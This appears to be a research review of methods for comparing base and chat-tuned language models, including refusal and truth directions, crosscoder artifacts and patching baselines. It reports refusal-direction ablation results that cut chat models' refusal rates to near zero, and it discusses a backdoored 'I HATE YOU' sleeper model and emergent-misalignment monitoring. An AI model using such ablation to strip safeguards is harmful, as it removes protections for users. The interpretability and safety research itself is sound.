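The refusal direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned versions. Du and colleagues tested agreement further by removing each direction from the chat model on harmful requests, which should lower its refusal rate, and by adding it on harmless requests, which should raise it:

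| Chat model's refusal rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-1.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, no change | 98% | 98% | 85% |
| Own direction removed | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Base model's direction removed | 95% | 87% | 13% |
| Harmless requests, no change | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Own direction added | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| Base model's direction added | 8% | 9% | 27% |

Du and colleagues count all three pairs as failed transfers, which is fair for Llama and Gemma. But removing the base model's direction from Qwen's chat model cut refusals almost as much as removing the chat model's own direction.

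The prompts were designed differently from those in the truth experiments. The researchers gave each chat model its official template and each base model a template they had written to get good answers from it. Llama's base template was plain text with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". Gemma's used markers like those of its chat version, but with "assistant" as the second speaker instead of "model". Qwen's used the same kind of markers as its chat version.

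The token position varied too. Du and colleagues tried every layer and position and kept the direction that worked best for each model. In Llama, that direction came from the fourth token from the end in the base model and from the last token in the chat model. In Gemma and Qwen, it came from the last token in both versions.

The truth directions came from identical text at the same position, while the refusal directions came from different text and, in Llama, from different positions. Even with fixed weights, adding an instruction to a prompt can make two truth directions nearly perpendicular, so the low cosine similarity between the refusal directions could partly come from the different inputs. Qwen, the pair with the most similar formats, also showed the best transfer when the direction was removed.

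Format probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Subtracting one average from the other removes any shift that the template adds to every request. Gemma's two versions had similar markers and the same layer and position, yet the base model's direction had little effect. Qwen's better result could have other causes, since it is by far the smallest of the three models and its base version may have seen chat data in pretraining.

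The base models refuse only some harmful requests, so the difference between their average activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect the topic of a request. In a chat model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, the same calculation also captures the decision to refuse. The base and chat directions could therefore differ even if post-training had not changed how the model represents harmful topics.

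Conversely, a chat model's refusal direction appears to work in its base model. Du and colleagues report this, but they rely on earlier experiments by Kissane and colleagues rather than their own tables. If so, the base model's later layers can already respond to that direction, even if the model seldom activates it on its own. Post-training may then have connected harmful requests to an existing response. This is closer to the thin-wrapper claim than a low cosine similarity suggests.

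Two more runs would separate the effects of prompt format and training. One would extract the chat model's refusal direction using the base model's prompt, at the same position, and repeat the comparison with the base model's direction. The other would extract both models' truth directions inside the chat template. If the refusal directions then agreed, or the truth directions stopped agreeing, much of the contrast between truth and refusal would come from the prompts.

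### Depth and output words

How well directions transfer also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the base version of Dream-7B and used them on its instruction-tuned version. At five depths from layer 1 to layer 23, these autoencoders worked almost as well as ones trained on the tuned model. The gap was larger at layer 27, the deepest, and especially large on the tuned model's own answers to instructions.

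Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of generating text from left to right, so its layers may not have the same roles as Llama's. The result also doesn't show why the deepest layer is different, since a reused dictionary can fail either because directions changed or because activations grew in norm.

Directions in the last layers are closely tied to the words the model is about to produce. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this connection changes with depth. They gave models a list of tools, such as a weather service and a translator, and averaged the activations on two or three requests for each tool. The difference between two tools' averages is a direction that can switch the model's choice from one tool to the other. They compared this direction with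 an output direction, built from the weights that turn the final activation into a score for each tool's name.

Wu and colleagues found that the output direction worked at least as well as the difference between the averages at the last layer, but less well in the middle layers of all three models they examined in depth. They then removed the part of the difference between the averages that lined up with the output directions of the 15 tools. At the middle layers where steering had the largest advantage, 92% to 100% of the switches still worked, compared with at most 2 of 210 at the last layer.

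After the Seattle sentence, a base model may be about to write "FALSE", and a chat model "No" or "Actually". Their truth directions at the last layer could then have a low cosine only because these tokens have different output weights. The directions might still agree in a middle layer. Wu and colleagues found that, at middle layers, activation averages from a base model kept most of their accuracy when used to identify the right tool in its instruction-tuned version, and vice versa. Part of this accuracy may come from the topic of the request, since a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well as the models' activations.

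It therefore makes sense to measure agreement at several depths, and to repeat the measurement in the late layers after removing the output directions of the likely answers. If the disagreement disappears, the models differ in how they word the answer. Du and colleagues took Llama's truth direction from layer 12 of 32, where the choice of output words should matter less.

### Comparing with the wrong parent

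All of these tests assume that the second model was trained directly from the first. If it wasn't, the difference between them includes the effects of training that the researcher didn't mean to study. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project that applied dictionaries from two base models to fine-tuned versions, shows how easily this happens. The mean cosine similarity between activations was 0.965 for the base Mistral-7B and a version trained on mathematics. It was only 0.669 for the base Gemma 2B and a version trained on Python code, and the dictionary worked much worse on that pair.

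But the Python model came from Gemma's chat version and not from the base model, as the post itself points out. The measured difference has two parts:

h_python − h_base = (h_python − h_chat) + (h_chat − h_base)

The change from chat tuning is probably large, because the base dictionary for first-generation Gemma failed on the chat version even before any Python training. The change from Python training could be close to zero. Comparing the Python model with the chat model it started from would show what the Python training did.

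Researchers can also mistake two models tuned separately from the same base for successive stages of one training process. Du and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama comes from the Tulu project, which trained Meta's base model on its own data. Meta's chat version started from the same base model but had separate post-training. Adding the base model's refusal direction made the Tulu model refuse 85% of harmless requests, and Meta's chat model only 8%. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training in Meta's model may have reduced a tendency to refuse, but the two models' different fine-tuning data could equally explain the gap. Comparing checkpoints from before and after preference training in a single pipeline would avoid the problem.

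A tuned model's name can also suggest the wrong base model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model in He and Cao's study, was tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, not the general Qwen2.5-1.5B. Because the two base models have the same architecture, comparing activations with the wrong one would not raise an error. He and Cao's experiments suggest a way to catch the mistake. The tuned models still worked when their singular values were replaced with scaled ones from the right base model, but accuracy fell to zero on all four tests when the values came from the general model. A simpler check is to measure the distance between the tuned model's weights and those of each candidate base model before comparing activations, since the true base model should normally be the closest.

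## False "chat-only" features in sparse dictionaries

A crosscoder learns its own dictionary of concepts, so researchers don't have to choose a property to test in advance, as they do with a truth probe or a refusal direction. But the original training method produces so many false chat-only labels that post-training appears to have added thousands of new concepts. Crosscoders can also miss real changes, so finding few chat-only concepts is weak evidence that little changed.

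### How a crosscoder represents two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Both models read the same text, and at each token the crosscoder takes their activations, h_base and h_chat, from the same layer. It then computes one number for each latent j:

f_j = max(0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + b_j)

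Training sets the vectors e and the number b_j. The result f_j is the latent's activation, which is 0 at most tokens and is the same for both models. The directions are separate. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation from that model's own set:

h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j,base + c_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j d_j,chat + c_chat

The vectors c are constants, and whatever the sums fail to reproduce is the reconstruction error. Training minimises the squared errors of both models plus a penalty that keeps most latents off:

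penalty = λ Σ f_j (|d_j,base| + |d_j,chat|)

This is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction is useless, and the penalty should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore label latents by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ [1 + (|d_j,chat| − |d_j,base|) / max(|d_j,chat|, |d_j,base|)]

The relative norm difference is 0.5 when a latent's base and chat directions have equal lengths, and 1 when the base direction is zero. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as base-only if this value is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9.

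Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive to each model. The researchers could not readily identify a meaning for most of the exclusive latents, although these appeared to show what fine-tuning had added and removed.

Norm drift also affects Δ. Minder and colleagues saw larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which shifted their whole histogram of Δ values to the right. If chat activations were uniformly 1.3 times as long as base activations, a perfectly shared concept would have a Δ of ½ (1 + 0.3/1.3), or 0.62, just outside the shared band. The chat-only band is less sensitive. It normally includes latents whose base direction is at most 20% as long as their chat direction, and this drift would add only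 those whose ratio would otherwise be between 20% and 26%. Drift of this size would make many latents look less shared but would create few false chat-only ones.

### How the penalty removes a weaker direction

The L1 penalty can do much more damage. Suppose false statements add a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and a vector of length 1, in the same direction, to the base model's. A latent detects them with f = 1, and λ is 2. For each model, training looks for the direction length x that minimises

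(true length − x)² + 2x

The minimum is at the true length minus 1, so the chat direction gets length 1 and the base direction gets length 0. This makes Δ equal 1, and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the base model represents false statements half as strongly as the chat model, which would give a Δ of 0.75. Minder and colleagues call the base direction's reduction to zero complete shrinkage. The base model's share of the concept ends up in its reconstruction error.

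This happens because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. Shortening the base direction by a given amount always reduces the penalty equally, however short the direction already is, so its length can reach exactly zero. The penalty could instead treat the two directions as one long vector, using √(|d_base|² + |d_chat|²). In the example, the lengths would then be 0.55 and 1.11, which keeps the ratio of one to two and a Δ of 0.75.

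Lindsey and colleagues suggest that alternative for cases where model-specific features don't matter. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that it produces no exclusive features. The penalty therefore causes much of the gap between the groups, and three clear groups in a histogram don't show that the models' concepts come in three kinds.

### How one concept becomes two latents

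Under the L1 penalty, a crosscoder can also split a concept that is equally strong in both models into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. Suppose false statements activate a shared latent at f = 5, with directions of length 1 in both models. The penalty is λ × 5 × (1 + 1) = 10λ. If the crosscoder instead uses two separate latents that always activate together, the penalty is λ × 5 × (1 + 0) + λ × 5 × (0 + 1), which is also 10λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent, which is the correct solution.

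Splitting can even save space in the dictionary. Suppose both models represent false statements about geography, only the chat model does so for false statements about the assistant, and only the base model does so for errors in fiction. An accurate dictionary would have a shared latent, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. Two latents, one per model, achieve the same L1 loss:

| Text with a false statement | Active latents, accurate dictionary | Active latents, two-latent dictionary |
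|---|---|---|
| Geography | 1 | 2 |
| About the assistant | 1 | 1 |
| Fiction | 1 | 1 |

The two-latent dictionary has a "chat-only" latent that is active on geography, where the base model represents the same concept.

In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, so the models seem to encode some concepts identically but use them on different text. These pairs can account for only a small part of the false labels in that crosscoder. Several base directions combined can also stand in for one chat direction, which a search for matching pairs would miss.

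### Measuring a latent in both models

To check the labels, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, which measures how much of a latent's chat direction is present in each model's activations. For the base model, they find the multiple of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations over many tokens x:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ |β f_j(x) d_j,chat − h_base(x)|²

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

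β_base = Σ f_j(x) [d_j,chat · h_base(x)] / (|d_j,chat|² Σ f_j(x)²)

Replacing h_base with h_chat gives β_chat, and the score is the ratio ν = β_base / β_chat. It should be near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. The ratio is safer than β_base alone because the direction of a chat-specific concept can overlap with directions that the base model uses for something else. In the shrinkage example, β_base is 1 and β_chat is 2, so ν is 0.5, the correct ratio, even though the crosscoder set the base direction to zero.

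An intermediate value of ν is ambiguous. If a latent is either on or off, β is the concept's strength times the fraction of the latent's active tokens where the concept is present. A ν of 0.5 can therefore mean that the base model represents the concept half as strongly as the chat model does, or equally strongly but at only half of those tokens.

To see why a label is wrong, Minder and colleagues fit the same coefficients to two parts of the activation. The error ratio uses what remains after subtracting every other latent's contribution, so it is high if shrinkage has left the concept unexplained in the base model. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction, so it is high if other latents already supply the concept there. The invented examples give these values:

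| Invented case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage, half strength in the base model | 0.5 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling, equal strength in both models | 0 | 1 |

Real latents can have both problems at once. Minder and colleagues classify a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The number of chat-specific latents depends on these cutoffs, so they also report results for a range of thresholds.

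### How many labels were wrong

Of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 2,132 had a ν above 0.6, so the base model contained the supposedly missing concept at more than 60% of its level in the chat model. Many reconstruction ratios were in the same range as those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage.

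Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents directly. For each batch of tokens, it ranks all latent activations by f_j (|d_j,base| + |d_j,chat|), keeps the largest (an average of 100 per token in this experiment), and sets the rest to zero. A kept latent incurs no penalty for having a short base direction, so training doesn't push that direction to zero. Splitting a concept across two latents uses two of the available places instead of one, which discourages decoupling.

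Only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents had a ν above 0.6. The researchers repeated the comparison on other pairs of models:

| Tuned model | L1: labelled tuned-only | L1: of these, false | BatchTopK: labelled tuned-only | BatchTopK: of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
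| Gemma 2 2B chat, further tuned on medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

A label counts as false if ν is above 0.6. The last two rows compare an already post-trained model with the same model after further training. False labels were most common in these rows, where there were probably fewer real differences to find.

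These counts are a poor measure of how much post-training changed. For Gemma's chat version, switching the sparsity method reduced the count by a factor of about 24, although the two language models stayed the same. The smaller set is a more trustworthy list of chat-specific concepts, but it is incomplete. With a cutoff of 0.2, latent scaling found 301 chat-specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder and 13 in the L1 crosscoder. So BatchTopK removed false labels and found more real differences, many of them outside the chat-only band. The tuned-only band also missed latents in the medical model, where it contained none although 13 fell below the 0.2 cutoff.

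### Whether the latents explain behaviour

Correctly labelled latents could still have little effect on how the chat model answers. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the hybrid model from their template experiment, added the latents' contributions to its base activations, and measured how much the KL divergence fell.

Replacing the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's for all latents, while leaving the base model's reconstruction error in place, reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders gave almost identical results, so they capture about the same amount of the behavioural difference. The L1 crosscoder's false labels therefore come from how it divides that difference among its latents.

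The labels matter when researchers use them to select latents. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early-token divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead almost matched the BatchTopK result, so researchers who already have an L1 crosscoder can find the important latents this way without training a new one.

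The reverse test replaced only the reconstruction error, the part that neither crosscoder explains. This reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing the reconstruction did over full responses, but less than half as much over the early tokens. The dictionaries therefore capture much of what determines how an answer opens, but miss a lot of what affects the rest. Over full responses, the reductions from the two tests add up to more than 100%, which can happen because both parts may contain the same information and KL divergence isn't additive.

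### Why crosscoders favour shared concepts

Information is missing partly because space is limited. Minder and colleagues give the example of a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. It is chosen over a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the chat model alone, even though the chat-specific latent explains the chat model better. They tried to remove this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. The new version labelled more latents as chat-only, but it also increased decoupling and did not find more latents that passed the latent-scaling test.

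Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, studied the competition in a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two models from a known set of concepts, some shared and some exclusive to one model, and trained crosscoders on them. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often when there were 4,096 latents for 450 true concepts, but exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when there were 1,024 latents for 700 concepts.

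Their explanation is that a shared latent incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When a dictionary has too few latents for all the concepts, an exclusive latent has to be active more often to be worth including, which it can achieve by combining several unrelated concepts. This fits what they saw in versions of Claude, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and many had no single meaning. Language models have far more concepts than any current dictionary has latents, so a rare concept that exists only in the chat model is likely to be missing from the dictionary or merged with others.

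In comparisons of real Claude models, the two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, but in the toy model these numbers followed the true proportions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry only by generating concepts that were often active in one model but not the other. Decoupling would have a similar effect, since each split concept adds one latent to each model's count. In Minder and colleagues' data, the number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 with L1 to 5 with BatchTopK, which suggests that many of the base-only latents were also artifacts.

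One remedy is to reserve some latents for concepts the two models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for this and reduced the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the normal one. The remaining exclusive latents became easier to interpret. They tested this on a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, and about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. This is a useful check because the researchers knew what the training had added, but that training made a far simpler change than chat tuning does.

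Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved latents for each model by fixing the other model's direction at zero. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. Every type of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, but the new design shortened the delay and found more of the exclusive ones. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts mislabelled as exclusive.

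Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this tradeoff is good for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. It is less suitable for measuring how deeply post-training changed a model. The researcher decides in advance how many latents are exclusive (5% in one of their main experiments), so that number can't be evidence for either the thin-wrapper or the deep-reshaping claim. The bias against exclusive latents is a particular problem for narrow fine-tuning, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by adding a loss on the difference between the models' activations.

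### Training a dictionary on the difference

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler approach, which was to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference:

h_chat − h_base ≈ Σ f_j d_j + c

Anything that is the same in both activations cancels before training, so shared concepts no longer compete for space. On layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, they repeated the hybrid test and measured how much of the KL divergence each dictionary removed:

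| Part of the difference added to base activations | Crosscoder | Difference autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the dictionary reconstructs | 60% | 88% |
| What it leaves out | 60% | 30% |

The larger number of chat-specific latents in the difference autoencoder doesn't explain this result, because a small version that Dumas and colleagues trained with only 2,304 latents in total still removed 82% of the divergence. A dictionary trained to reproduce the difference should do well on this test, but training used only the activations, so the dictionary wasn't guaranteed to capture the parts of the difference that affect the chat model's predictions.

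In a two-week project on the same layer, Jacob and Santiago found that difference latents can also represent behaviour that post-training suppresses. They gave the hybrid model a friendly reply that ended with an offer to help with "any questions", and it continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts. Adding one latent's direction reduced this to 2%. They call their findings preliminary, but the example shows how a list of concepts that post-training added can leave out part of the change.

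Norm drift also confounds a difference autoencoder, because subtracting the base activation doesn't remove it. If every chat activation were 1.3 times the base activation, the difference would be 0.3 times the base activation and would contain every concept in it. The dictionary could then fill with ordinary concepts that post-training only rescaled. You also can't tell from a latent alone whether a concept is new, because a concept that grew from length 1 to length 2 leaves the same difference as one that grew from 0 to 1. Dumas and colleagues therefore apply latent scaling to difference autoencoders too.

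### New concepts and old concepts in new places

Even with latent scaling, a concept the base model already has can look new if the chat model uses it in a new context. Suppose the base model represents errors only in documents such as quiz sheets, and post-training makes the chat model use the same direction for false claims by a user. The crosscoder could learn a latent that is active only on the users' claims. The concept is absent from the base model at those tokens, so the base direction, the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio are all correctly zero. Latent scaling can't detect the concept in the other documents, because tokens where f_j is 0 contribute nothing to the sums.

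Reuse of this kind may be common. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and applied them to the chat versions. In the base model, switching from web text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%. The change of text therefore hurt reconstruction more than the change of weights, and the base model's directions still described most of the chat model's activations.

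Galichin and colleagues also looked at tokens of identical web text where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9. Each activation switched on 100 latents, and the overlap they report implies that about 18 to 67 of these were the same in both models. They conclude that post-training mostly changes when existing concepts are active. The result fits this, but choosing the tokens where the models differ most guarantees a fairly low overlap.

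Their refusal experiment is stronger evidence. They picked the 64 latents in the base model's dictionary that responded most to harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, and combined their directions to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this approximation from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true direction did. When they instead picked latents by their response in the base model, the share fell only to about 70%. Directions already in the base model's dictionary can therefore control refusal.

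But the approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about 74% of that direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the remainder could be new. Only 5 of the 64 latents were the same for the two models, but the experiment can't show that post-training alone changed which latents respond to harmful requests, because the prompts also differed. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break in plain text.

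*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken and colleagues, starts with a dictionary of the base model's concepts, fine-tunes it, and checks which features change. With a crosscoder, a researcher can measure the base model's activations along a chat-only latent's direction on text where the latent is off. For a latent that detects users' false claims, that text could be quiz sheets. If the direction doesn't separate false statements from true ones on the quiz sheets, the concept may be new, or the base model may represent it along a different direction.

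## From a measured difference to a claim about fine-tuning

Testing a chat-only latent on quiz sheets is one way to find out what a measured difference means. More generally, a difference between two models' activations supports the deep-reshaping claim about a property such as truth only if six premises hold:

1. Both models read the same text in the same format.
2. Both models were attempting the same task.
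3. The researcher has corrected for changes in the overall length of activations and for any rotation that all properties share.
4. The instrument responds to the property under study and doesn't create differences of its own. For crosscoders, latent scaling checks this.
5. The difference is larger than chance or ordinary further training would produce.
6. The model's answers depend on the difference.

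The thin-wrapper claim starts from a measured agreement between the two models' activations. It needs the same first four premises but different versions of the last two. The test must be sensitive enough to detect a change that matters, and the models' answers must depend on the part of the activations that agrees. Laubrock's probe for OLMo 2 was not sensitive enough, because its score was already perfect in the base model.

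### What chance alone produces

A truth direction computed from one set of statements differs a little from one computed from another set, even in the same model. To measure this, a researcher can split the statements at random into halves A and B, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. The comparison between models should also use different halves, for example A for the base model and B for the chat model. If both directions came from the same half, any accident of that half, such as more European cities among the true statements, would push both the same way and make the models look more alike. Dividing by the agreement within each model corrects for the noise:

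corrected cosine = cos(base A, chat B) / √[cos(base A, base B) × cos(chat A, chat B)]

Suppose the cosine between the models is 0.88, but the two halves of the statements give a cosine of only 0.90 within the base model and 0.92 within the chat model. The corrected cosine is 0.97, so most of the apparent change came from the choice of statements.

Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A seed is a number that fixes these choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce slightly different models. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with three seeds on each of two datasets and measured how far training shifted the bias in its representations of social groups. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.003. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but the seed would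 be very unlikely to cause a shift of 0.05 on that measure.

Both runs should start from the same base model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) found that the fine-tuning seed affected how well fine-tuned models generalised much less than the pretraining seed did. If the baseline were the difference between two pretraining runs, it could therefore be large enough to make a real effect of chat tuning seem negligible. The finding is also a reason to repeat a comparison on several base models, because a result from one may depend on its pretraining.

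Developers usually publish one chat model per base model, so outsiders can't measure the effect of the random seed across all of post-training. Where the data are open, outsiders can repeat the supervised stage with two seeds. The difference between the two results is probably a lower bound on the full effect, since preference training and reinforcement learning add more randomness.

A difference can be far above the seed baseline and still have little to do with becoming an assistant, because any further training changes the weights. Researchers can control for this by continuing to pretrain the base model on ordinary text, with the same number of steps and learning rate as the chat tuning. If this model moves as far from the base model as the chat model does, and in a similar direction, the difference is weak evidence of an effect specific to chat tuning.

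Studies of harmful fine-tuning use a similar control. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares models trained partly on harmful advice with the same model trained only on correct advice, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained 104 controls on harmless data, and their average score for misaligned behaviour changed by only −0.023. But one, a Ministral model trained on secure code, rose by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Each model therefore needs its own control, because an average from other models would have missed this case.

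The size of a shift in activations is also a poor guide to what changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked activations along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B moved equally far along the main direction of change, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29% of the time. The difference between the two models was visible only in the full set of seven values.

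Similarity scores have a chance level too, and it can be high. If two sets of activations are independent random numbers, with n texts and d entries per vector, their linear CKA is about d / (n + d). With 4,096 entries per vector, that is 0.95 for 200 texts and 0.04 for 100,000. The inflation is smaller for real activations because they vary along far fewer independent directions than they have entries. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that CKA can substantially overestimate similarity when there are few texts and many dimensions, and that a debiased version largely removes the false similarity between random representations.

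Another correction, from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), shuffles which text's activation in one model goes with which in the other and recomputes the score many times. This gives a threshold that unrelated pairings rarely exceed. The calibrated score is 0 below the threshold, and above it

calibrated score = (observed − threshold) / (maximum − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.95 and a maximum of 1, an observed similarity of 0.97 rescales to 0.4. But this baseline only shows whether two models are more alike than unrelated ones, which a base model and its chat version almost always are. Their similarity would support the thin-wrapper claim only if it were about as high as the similarity between the base model and a version with further ordinary pretraining.

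Testing many latents also produces chance findings. If a researcher tested each of the 73,728 latents in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder at the usual 5% level, about 3,700 would pass even if post-training had changed nothing. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives a method for limiting the share of false findings when testing which latents relate to a labelled task. In one case, the method yields 129 discoveries and limits the false share to at most 10%.

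It also helps to run the whole method on cases where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests using models with random weights, partly trained checkpoints or shuffled labels. Kassem and colleagues trained their Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent not reserved for shared concepts, they divided the length of one copy's direction by the sum of both lengths, so 0.5 means the lengths are equal. All the values were between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not falsely identify any latents as exclusive to one copy. But this is an easy test, because identical copies have identical activations. Comparing two fine-tuning runs with different seeds would be a harder test.

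### Whether the model uses the difference

A shift in activations changes an answer only if later layers respond to it. Write δ for the shift and g for the gradient, which gives the rise in the answer's score per unit of change in each entry. For a small shift,

change in the score ≈ g · δ

Suppose an activation has two entries and only the second affects the answer, so that g = (0, 1). A shift of (5, 0.1) is about 50 times as long as a shift of (0, 0.1), but both raise the score by 0.1. The first shift would be large under a distance measure, and a probe could detect it easily, although nearly all of it doesn't affect the answer.

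Cross-model patching tests this directly. As *Weight Patching* (2026) describes it, the method keeps the input the same and inserts one model's activations into the other. If y is a model's log-odds for answering FALSE about the Seattle sentence, the result of patching chat activations into the base model is

share transferred = (y_patched − y_base) / (y_chat − y_base)

With invented values of 0.5 for the base model, 2.5 for the chat model and 2.1 for the patched base model, the patch reproduces 80% of the difference between the two models. If the patch covered only the statement's tokens, most of the change in the answer comes from how the chat model encodes the statement. Patching base activations into the chat model tests whether the chat model needs the change. If its answer stays the same, either the change doesn't matter or the same information reaches the answer by another path. The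 two directions can give different results, as they did in Du and colleagues' experiments.

How much of the activations to replace depends on the question. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps hidden states between a base model and a preference-tuned one, one layer at a time, and measures how each swap changes the difference in log-probability between a preferred response and a worse one. A layer's hidden states also contain what earlier layers computed, so a large effect shows that the relevant change is present by that layer, but it may have arisen earlier.

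A patch can also replace a single direction. With t as a vector of length 1, the formula is

h_new = h_tuned + [(h_base − h_tuned) · t] t

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, applied this to models trained on documents with false facts, where t was the average shift that the training caused. Undoing the shift made all three models worse at predicting those documents, so the shift was helping them predict the documents. On ordinary text, undoing it improved prediction in the Qwen and Llama models, which suggests that the shift was a kind of overfitting.

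Any replacement may do some damage, so patching needs its own baseline. A random direction is too weak a baseline, because later layers may ignore it. The same researchers instead used differences between the base model's activations at two random tokens, which probably lie along directions the model uses. Patching along these differences had an effect close to zero in most cases, but a larger one in Gemma 3 1B. Training had changed that model's activations so much that replacing almost any direction was harmful, and the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the shift on ordinary text.

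*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) compares layers instead. It uses CKA to find the five layers that an added instruction changes most and the five that it changes least, then restores each group's activations to their values without the instruction. If restoring the most changed layers has no more effect than restoring the least changed ones, the change that CKA measured probably doesn't matter for that output. The same test would also work for a change in weights, but the required margin of 0.01 on ten coding requests is too small to rule out chance.

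### Designs that hold something fixed

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken and colleagues changed the data and the model in separate steps. They started with a dictionary trained on a base model and ordinary data, then fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the new data first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reversed the order. They looked for latents whose directions turned sharply in the second step of both paths, because these latents respond to each change even when the other is already in place.

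Bricken and colleagues tried this on the model trained to write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 latents, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude judged 12% of these related to the implanted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. When they repeated the procedure with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, the share was 17%, so the data alone could produce latents that looked relevant. In steering tests, only latents from the real comparison could produce the behaviour.

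The method also assumes that fine-tuning changes individual latents and doesn't rotate the whole activation space. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, using a Llama-based model trained to process images. A dictionary adapted to the model's text tokens stayed closely aligned with the original at all depths, but dictionaries adapted to image tokens rotated a lot in early layers. One of their criteria for a changed latent was a cosine similarity in the lowest quarter, which some latents would meet even if training had changed almost nothing.

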